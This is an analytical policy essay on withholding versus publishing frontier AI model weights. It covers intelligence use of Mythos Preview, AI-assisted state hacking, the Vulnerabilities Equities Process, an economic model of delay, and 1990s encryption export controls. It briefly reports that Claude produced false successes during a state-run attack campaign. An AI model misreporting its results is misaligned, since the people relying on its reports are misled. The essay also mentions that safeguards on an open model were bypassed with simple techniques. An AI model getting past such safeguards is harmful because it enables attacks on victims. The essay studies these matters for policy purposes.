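Intelligence agencies also got access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, was using the model. One source said the NSA was among the organisations Anthropic hadn't named, and that others in the Defense Department were using the model as well. The report rests on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Britain's intelligence agencies said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

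It isn't known what the NSA does with the model. Other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems, and the NSA also has defensive duties, including protecting military networks. But a flaw that the model finds in widely used software during defensive work can also be used to attack every foreign government running that software. Once the agency has the result, no technical safeguard can distinguish defensive from offensive use.

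The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had moved in February to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". It had demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have downloaded them and ignored these limits. Withholding weights can therefore restrain a developer's own government, but only while the developer is willing to refuse and the government can't force it to agree.

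The June order against Anthropic's newest models showed how forcefully a government can act. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limits on access deserve more scrutiny if officials can use safety measures as political leverage over companies.

Restricting access also doesn't guarantee control. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor.

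### State-backed attacks

The best-documented state attack involving AI used a hosted American model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it was confident worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The model's output also included false successes, such as passwords that didn't work.

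Withholding Claude's weights did not stop a well-funded state from using the model, but it did allow Anthropic to notice the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no developer would have seen anything.

States use open models as well. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that requested instructions during an attack from Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small Chinese open-weight model. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The software reached the model through an online service, so the service's provider could have cut off access. That would not have been possible if the attackers had run a downloaded copy.

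Both cases are from 2025 and involve models far weaker than Mythos Preview, and attackers now have better models than these. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects open models to help attackers write malicious software, run scams and find zero-days in secret. He wants people to stop focusing on denying attackers the best models.

There is less public evidence of attacks by the United States and its allies. This is little reason to think they carry out fewer, because the companies that expose state hackers are mostly American and report mainly on their own governments' rivals.

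### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

When an American agency learns of a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the White House published a charter in November 2017. ("Equities" here means the interests at stake.) The steps are roughly these:

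1. The agency submits the flaw to an office at the NSA, which tells the other agencies.
2. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. If they disagree about what to do, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department, but also departments such as Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.
4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the maker, within seven working days when possible. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

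The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attack could do and how likely a rival is to find the same flaw. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and considers whether the agency could get the same information another way. The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning allies in secret or limiting the government's own use.

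Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it in early 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then published the NSA's exploit. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many people hadn't installed it. In May 2017, North Korean hackers used the exploit in WannaCry, an attack that spread to about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away.

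Safety frameworks have nothing like the equities process. OpenAI asked whether Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Its framework didn't require anyone to ask what OpenAI or the US government would gain from having an ability that others lacked, or to argue on behalf of those who would go without. The equities process makes that advantage an explicit part of the decision. A comparable process for AI models could assign someone to argue for wider access and require a new decision every year.

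But the equities process does little to limit state power. It counts national advantage as a benefit, and only agencies of one government vote, so foreigners who run the flawed software have no vote. The process is also hard to check. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it hasn't said how many it kept secret.

AI should make disclosure the better choice more often, because secrets are worth less when many others can find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a flaw the government has kept secret. The chance that the rival has found it after three years is 14 percent. If AI raises the yearly chance to 30 percent, the three-year chance rises to 66 percent. AI could also overwhelm the board, whose procedure disclosed 39 flaws in one year and wasn't designed for a model that flags thousands in a month.

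Most flaws found in Project Glasswing never reach the board, because private companies find them and either fix them or report them to someone who can. If the NSA found a flaw with Mythos Preview, the charter would normally apply, though it allows exceptions when the government has a secrecy agreement with an outside partner.

### Nathan Lambert's changing view

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, supports open weights but has publicly expressed doubts about hacking risks. His views changed during 2026 as open models improved.

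When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Lambert objected to calls for limits on open models. He thought a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models gave society time to prepare while leaving a useful open ecosystem. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he also guessed that running an open model of that size would take about 100 advanced chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day. That would rule out most amateurs, but not a state or a rich criminal gang. Lambert accepted that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights became morally doubtful, but he thought it was too soon to say. He also objected to the alternative, in which the security of essential infrastructure around the world would depend on one private company.

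The delay was shorter than Lambert expected. In June, his *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) described Z.ai's model as a major advance for open agents. Z.ai itself was worried about the successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company published the weights after holding them back for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools.

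Anthropic tested the published model, GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one set of known browser flaws, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but didn't work on Claude models with safeguards. They acknowledge that defenders can also use GLM-5.3.

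Lambert considered this a test of the warnings made in April. On October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that there was little public evidence of any great change. He suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger.

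A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought people would muddle through.

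His evidence was always too weak to support the claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet without that head start. A month without a known disaster also doesn't prove much, because victims can take longer than that to discover a break-in and seldom learn which model the attacker used.

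Black October isn't clear evidence against him either. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed, so a rush of disclosures can mean that defence is working. Nobody has shown that open models caused most of the attacks, and Lambert had written earlier that month that public reports mostly blamed closed ones. The events do show that hacking ability can spread widely without immediate collapse, and that the burden falls heavily on the people who have to make repairs.

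### Whose power a cyber limit restrains

A limit on publishing models that are good at hacking restrains some states. A small country without skilled hackers can't buy a team like the NSA's, but it could download a model that does part of that team's work. The limit keeps such a model from that country as well as from criminal gangs. This lasts only until someone publishes an equally good model, which happened less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. That June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already called for urgent preparation. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking AI in safe hands.

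China would lose much less than a small country, because its state hackers are experienced and its developers can train models nearly as good as the best American ones.

A cyber limit gives the United States and its closest allies an advantage that grows with every month of restriction, because their agencies can use the restricted models while most other governments can't. It restrains them only through its side effects. If partners use the time to repair widely used software, the NSA loses some of its secret ways into foreign computers.

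OpenAI's Critical level also restrained OpenAI itself. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous even before release, so the company had to pause training runs and spend computing power on monitoring. Since the programming skill used to break into systems also helps with AI research, these delays probably slowed OpenAI's progress towards more powerful models by a few weeks. A biological threshold wouldn't usually slow a developer in this way, because a model that knows how to make a virus can't make one on a company's servers.

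The limit is weakest against a government that uses AI on its own people. A security service that can order phone companies and internet providers to hand over data can watch its citizens without zero-days. It needs only a model that can read millions of messages and pick out the critics, which is ordinary office work. Such a model could be far below the High level for hacking, and would then pass a cyber test for release or sale.

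## Who is delayed when weights are withheld

A limit on publishing models that are good at hacking delays a small country more than it delays China. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this kind of difference mathematically. Withholding weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. If well-funded attackers find another way sooner than the people who defend hospitals and small software projects, withholding can delay the defenders more than the attackers.

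### Three groups and four policies

In Commey's model, a laboratory already has an AI system that helps with both attack and defence. Three groups would use it:

- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can afford to look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model.
- *Opportunistic attackers* would misuse a model that was easy to get, but wouldn't go to much trouble for one.
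- *Dispersed defenders*, such as volunteers who maintain software and organisations with small security teams, usually lack the adversaries' alternatives.

The laboratory can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards in published weights. In the baseline example, safeguards still deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, but they also make defenders 13 percent less effective.

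### Waiting for a substitute

Under controlled access, each adversary and each defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group has its own yearly rate, λ, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These are illustrative assumptions and don't come from data. After *t* years, the share of a large group that has found a substitute is:

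share with a substitute = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's first result is that withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. The comparison adds up all the time each group spends with a substitute, counting earlier years more heavily, at a discount rate of 0.35 a year. As a fraction of what the group would have if it got the model on the first day, its access is:

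λ ÷ (λ + 0.35)

That is 73 percent for adversaries and 67 percent for defenders. The fraction rises with λ, so the faster group always comes out ahead.

The second result is about what publication adds. Publishing gives everybody the model at once, so at any later date the gain is the share of a group that would still have been waiting, multiplied by how useful the model is to that group:

gain from release = usefulness × e^(−λ*t*)

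If the model is equally useful to everyone, publication adds most to whoever would have waited longest.

| Group | Rate per year | Share with a substitute after one year | Added by release after one year | Added by release after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points | 15 points |
| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points | 25 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points | Nearly 100 points |

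Defenders gain more from publication than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunistic attackers gain the most, because they would rarely have found a substitute. Developers' first biological thresholds concern novices, who are in much the same position as Commey's opportunistic attackers and need a published model much more than a state with an existing weapons programme does. The finding that defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries therefore gives little reason to relax those thresholds. It is more relevant to hacking, where many of the most dangerous attackers have other sources.

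### Why faster adversaries don't settle the question

Commey judges each policy by its total benefit to society minus its harm. Harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and it grows faster as the gap widens. Opportunistic misuse adds to the harm. Publishing the weights adds a further one-time harm, because nobody can recall them. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control.

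Withholding looks worse as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, and there may be a speed above which publishing is better. But if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is severe enough, controlled access is better however fast adversaries are. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publishing adds 82 percentage points to adversaries' access after a year and only 22 to defenders'.

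The case for publishing a model's weights is clearest when an adversary already has an equally good model. Withholding the weights then takes nothing away from that adversary, so only the other misuse and irreversible losses that withholding prevents can justify it.

With all inputs at their baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a 1.72-year head start. It scores −1.067 on Commey's scale, just ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and publication with minimal restrictions −1.955. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

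Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of cases in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. The speed of adversaries mattered less, with controlled access best in 25.3 percent of cases when they were slowest and 12.9 percent when they were fastest.

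These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values Commey allowed for each input. Controlled access won 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges. With wider ones, it won 32.3 percent, almost as many as safeguarded publication, which won 33.4 percent. The choice of ranges can therefore make withholding look rare or common without any change to the theory.

Better data would help. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how many attackers could act only if the weights were public. The open-weight lag can't replace these measurements, because a small hospital may need much longer than that to put a comparable model to use.

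### A head start for defenders

A head start works only if the chosen defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, adversaries have a rate λ and the window lasts *w* years, the chance of this is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)*w*))

In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. A one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending the window hardly helps.

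*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for giving defenders access first. In its model, an attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. A better AI model speeds up most of these steps for both sides, but users install repairs no faster. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were barely better off. When only defenders had Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26.

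Giving defenders a head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases, depending on which new model the laboratory was releasing. For Mythos Preview, with two software flaws at stake, the best head start was 168 days. Project Glasswing gave defenders this kind of early access.

The main weakness of Landolt and colleagues' model is that attackers can't get the new capability from anyone else during the head start, but Z.ai published the comparable GLM-5.3 before 168 days had passed. Commey's model allows for substitutes, which is probably why immediate publication does better in it. Landolt and colleagues also took each step's success rate from estimates by five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1.

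### From attackers and defenders to strong and weak

The same reasoning can apply to power if rival states and large firms are the fast group, and the public, small firms and small states are the slow one. The US order against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 led to unequal waits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some organisations with early access to Mythos Preview, such as Cisco, kept it, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. About two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Foreign customers had to wait a few more days, until the government lifted the order.

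*Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and the Beijing firm 360 Security meanwhile launched products that they presented as alternatives. Their marketing doesn't show that the products are equally good. But the episode suggests that political ties can matter as much as money, since the EU agency was not a poor or unskilled user.

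Small states depend heavily on open models built by others. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed spending. Most countries that want a national model fine-tune an open one, and 14 of the 25 model projects that name their starting point use Meta's Llama. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks building on open models is significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign closed ones, though it may still leave them dependent.

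The number of developers that withhold their weights therefore matters a great deal. In Commey's model, a group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route to a substitute. Suppose, with an invented split, that other developers' open releases contribute 0.60 to the slow group's rate of 0.70 and 0.25 to the fast group's rate of 0.95. If one laboratory withholds its weights, 61 percent of the fast group and 50 percent of the slow group have a substitute after a year, a gap of 11 points. If every developer withholds, the fast group's rate falls to 0.70 and the slow group's to 0.10, so 50 percent of the fast group and 10 percent of the slow group have a substitute after a year, a gap of about 40 points.

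Commey's basic model has no such common shock, because it treats each group's search as independent. Yet one is plausible, since a change of policy in Beijing could lengthen the wait for most of the world at once. The Atlantic Council observed in July that the strongest open models since 2025 had come from Chinese laboratories. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have long expected Beijing to close off these models, but that releases have continued.

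Commey's calculation leaves out the laboratory's own power, because the laboratory chooses the policy but isn't one of the groups whose capabilities count towards harm. In a contest for power, it would be the fastest group, since it has the model from the first day under every policy. A rival that quickly finds a substitute is a sign that withholding isn't working as a security measure, but is partly reassuring to someone worried about monopoly, because the laboratory won't be alone for long. The public could still face a handful of powerful organisations instead of one.

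According to Commey, a company that profits from controlled access may withhold more than is good for society, because it isn't harmed when defenders are excluded. A company may also publish too readily if a popular open model undercuts a competitor and other people suffer the misuse. Its preference is therefore poor evidence of which policy is best for anyone else.

### Partial access and the cost of chips

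In the model, access is all or nothing, and a substitute stays adequate permanently once somebody has it, so the gap between fast and slow groups closes by itself. At the baseline rates, it shrinks from 11 points after one year to 2 after five. These assumptions make sense for a fixed task, such as finding a known kind of software flaw, but not for competition between companies or states, where the slow group could obtain one AI model after another and never catch up.

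The baseline also lets everyone use published weights immediately and at no cost. In practice, people need hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A study described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training. People who have the hardware may still lack the skills. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found that members valued control over their data and costs but struggled with hardware limits and a steep learning curve.

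Under Commey's formula, at the baseline rates, publication adds more to the slow group than to the fast group after one year only if the slow group gets at least 78 percent (e^(−0.25)) as much use out of the model. A small firm might manage this when drafting contracts, but a small state trying to automate scientific research almost certainly wouldn't, because it lacks the chips.

Publication can even widen the gap for a while when adoption is slow. Suppose that large firms can use new weights at once, but small states need nine months to find chips and staff. Six months after publication, every large firm has the capability, but only 30 percent of small states do, because they found another substitute. Without publication, the figures would have been 38 and 30 percent. Publication therefore widens the gap from 8 points to 70, and the gap closes only in the ninth month. Such delays also matter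 for security. In Commey's extended model, which allows for them, immediate publication with safeguards beats a head start for defenders only if defenders put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

Falling prices should shorten these delays. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. It may soon be reasonable to treat computing as free for translating documents or answering routine enquiries, but that will remain a poor approximation for AI research, where running more copies of a model keeps helping.

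## Cryptography export controls in the 1990s

Until 2000, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The software cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody could recall it once it was abroad. Officials argued that terrorists, drug smugglers and hostile states would use it to hide their plans. They also wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications.

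### Munitions and 40-bit keys

The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies needed the department's approval to sell it abroad. The department had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review its decision. After a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could move mass-market programs with weak, 40-bit keys to a more lenient list run by the Commerce Department. Companies could export banking products with encryption of any strength, because officials thought the financial system was worth protecting.

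A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. An attacker who knows the encryption method can try one key after another until the message makes sense. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys:

number of keys = 2^(length in bits)

DES, the US government's standard cipher, had a 56-bit key. Trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as much work as trying every 40-bit key.

Encryption with 40-bit keys soon proved too weak. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, describes two cases in which it was broken. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took eight days to decrypt a test order sent to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology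 (MIT) did the same in eight days with one $83,000 computer. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

The table gives the time each machine would need to try every key, if it could test keys equally fast for all ciphers. On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of them.

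| Key length | Possible keys | MIT student's computer, 1996 | EFF's machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | Over 10^25 years | Over 10^20 years |

The council's committee looked for an analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and couldn't find one. It concluded that the figure was most likely a political compromise.

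### What officials wanted to protect

The government was fairly open about its interest in intercepting communications. In the lawsuit that led to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a senior State Department official testified that the spread of encryption would help "foreign intelligence targets to deny the United States Government access" to vital information. The official gave terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armies as examples.

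A National Research Council committee wrote that the ultimate goal of the export controls was to keep strong cryptography from potential targets of signals intelligence, the interception of communications. The controls also let the government see what companies were developing and influence it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their ability to intercept messages in the long run, so they were trying to delay the loss. The committee wrote in the preface to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that widespread use of cryptography would damage intelligence gathering.

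Fighting crime and gathering intelligence were both reasons for the same rule. A 40-bit limit made a smuggler's messages readable, but also those of a friendly government's trade ministry or a foreign company bidding against an American one. The rule therefore served state power even if the threat from criminals was real.

Police and the FBI had a similar interest in wiretaps at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. A copy of each chip's key would be split between two government agencies, and investigators with legal authority could get both halves and listen. According to Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT*, the administration's push for the chip turned an increasingly loud policy debate into the "First Crypto War". Few people bought Clipper phones, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could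 bypass the chip's mechanism for government access.

The administration didn't try to ban other encryption at home. Its *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* disclaimed any plan to do so, but called export controls necessary for national security and promised to work with industry on other ways of storing keys for investigators. In August 1995 it offered to ease exports of software with 64-bit keys if an approved party held copies of the keys. Breaking a 64-bit key takes about 17 million times as much work as breaking a 40-bit one (2^24). The government's main concern was being able to read messages, since it was willing to let criminals abroad have much stronger encryption as long as it had another way to read what they sent.

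### PGP, paper and the Commerce Department

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and other people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him from 1993 for possibly breaking the export rules. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 officials told Philip Karn, a network engineer, that he could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs without a licence but needed one to export the same programs on a disk. PGP's supporters used this difference by printing its source code as books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to make a version they could distribute legally.

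In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. Companies that promised to build in ways of recovering keys could export 56-bit products for two years. But as the Ninth Circuit noted, encryption still faced stricter rules than other software. Exporters couldn't use the usual exceptions for programs already public or available from foreign suppliers, and posting encryption code online counted as exporting it if foreigners could reach the page.

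### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and another program translates it into the object code that a computer runs. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish Snuffle, the State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, the academic paper about it and instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and the department later dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

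In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Daniel Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint, which American courts very rarely allow. The majority objected especially to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed contrary to national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline once a case had gone to the president, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

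The majority called its ruling narrow. It didn't hold that all software is speech, and it left open whether object code is. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was mainly a tool and that most people who exported it wanted to send a working tool rather than discuss one.

The ruling set no lasting precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge without a new decision.

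That month, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, decided *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. It also held that the Constitution protects source code. But the judges said that national security could outweigh that protection, and that courts should consider what the code does when judging a restriction. They sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new rules. Neither appeals case produced a final ruling that the government couldn't control encryption exports.

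### Why the controls fell

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to customers almost anywhere, except in countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism. Each product first had to pass one technical review. People could also post publicly available encryption source code if they notified the government. Encryption exports still required a licence by default, but most ordinary products were now exempt.

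Foreign competition was a weaker cause than critics of the controls claimed. By March 1996 the security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But the National Research Council read the brochures and manuals of foreign products and found serious faults in many of them, though American products weren't necessarily better. One British program accepted a one-character key. The Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption built in, and most people wanted encryption in the programs they already used. The council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, but it couldn't separate their effect from lack of interest, because few Americans used encryption either.

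Commercial pressure probably did the most to loosen the controls. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold the weaker, exportable version at home too. Netscape offered a downloadable browser with 40-bit encryption and a boxed one with up to 128 bits. Far more Americans used the download because it was convenient. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit component, which customers could replace with some effort. As online shopping and banking grew, weak encryption affected more customers and companies. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

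EFF's machine also ruled out the obvious compromise of keeping the limit at 56 bits, which the government might have done for years if breaking DES had still required a national laboratory. Litigation probably affected the timing, since the White House announced the relaxation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, but no court had forced it to act. Foreign skill in cryptography was also clear by October 2000, when the government chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

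### FREAK and Logjam

The weak versions caused trouble long after companies could sell strong ones. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, programmers gave both sides an "export" option so that American servers could talk to foreign browsers. Products qualified for easy export only if they exchanged keys using numbers of at most 512 bits. These numbers are much longer than 40 bits because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. Many servers still accepted the export option 15 years after the rules changed.

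In March 2015 researchers, including a team at INRIA, announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message to ask for the export option. A faulty browser would then accept a 512-bit key even though it had asked for a strong one. The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for a long time, so the attacker could reuse a broken key. About a third of secure websites that browsers trusted still accepted export keys.

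Two months later researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number, so after a single week-long calculation an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute. More than 8 percent of the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. The export controls were meant to make foreigners' messages easier for the US government to read, but any competent criminal could exploit the flaws they left behind, against Americans as well as foreigners.

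### Comparing encryption with model weights

Weeraman's *Because We Can* (2026) compares the encryption controls with the US order that briefly shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Both treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it. Weeraman thinks the old controls restricted only American sellers and their foreign customers, but this understates their effect in the mid-1990s, when few foreign companies sold anything as convenient as American software. The argument is stronger for open weights today, because the best open models are Chinese. In early December 2026, the best American open model was almost twice as far behind the leading hosted models as the best Chinese one was.

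Encryption software most closely resembles AI models in how easily it can be copied. The National Research Council warned that one program taken abroad could "serve as the seed for an unlimited number of reproductions", and the same is true of a published model. It also observed that major powers made their own ciphers, while smaller companies and poorer governments were more likely to need products from established sellers. The controls therefore had the least effect on the most capable targets, and withholding model weights may have the same limitation now.

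Fixed technical limits go out of date. The 40-bit key limit agreed in 1992 was too strict within a few years, because buyers needed longer keys to stay safe. A limit of 10^26 training operations or 2 trillion parameters will probably also age quickly, but by becoming too loose, as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation and fewer parameters.

Encryption differs greatly from AI models, though. It mainly defends its user, and one person's strong encryption doesn't make anyone else's messages easier to read. It can hide a terrorist's plans but can't help him make a virus. The world has been able to live with widespread strong encryption since 2000, but that is very little evidence about whether it could live with a published model that reliably guided beginners through making a biological weapon, because one successful attack could kill millions.

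The cost of training makes model weights easier to control than encryption software. A student could write the encryption program Snuffle and an ordinary computer could run it, whereas few organisations can afford to train a leading model. A government therefore has fewer suppliers to watch and can restrict the chips those suppliers need. The same cost weakens the political case for openness. Strong encryption gave a citizen with a cheap computer nearly the same secrecy as a ministry, but published weights don't give that citizen nearly the same power as a company with 100,000 chips.

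The court cases behind the slogan "code is speech" may not protect developers who release model weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the judges protected source code because people read it to learn ideas. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so they are closer to object code, and the Bernstein majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code. Weights are also far longer when printed. Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program, took up four pages, while Kimi K3 would fill more than 900 million, assuming one character per parameter and 3,000 characters a page.

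Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech just because they convey information about the model. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works, but this doesn't make selling padlocks a form of speech. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, but notes that most users rely on hosted models and don't need the weights.

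Other lawyers disagree or are unsure. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to protection as pure speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the Constitution probably doesn't protect weights, but they would still class limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, supports a constitutional challenge but wants lawyers to find better arguments than "code is speech".

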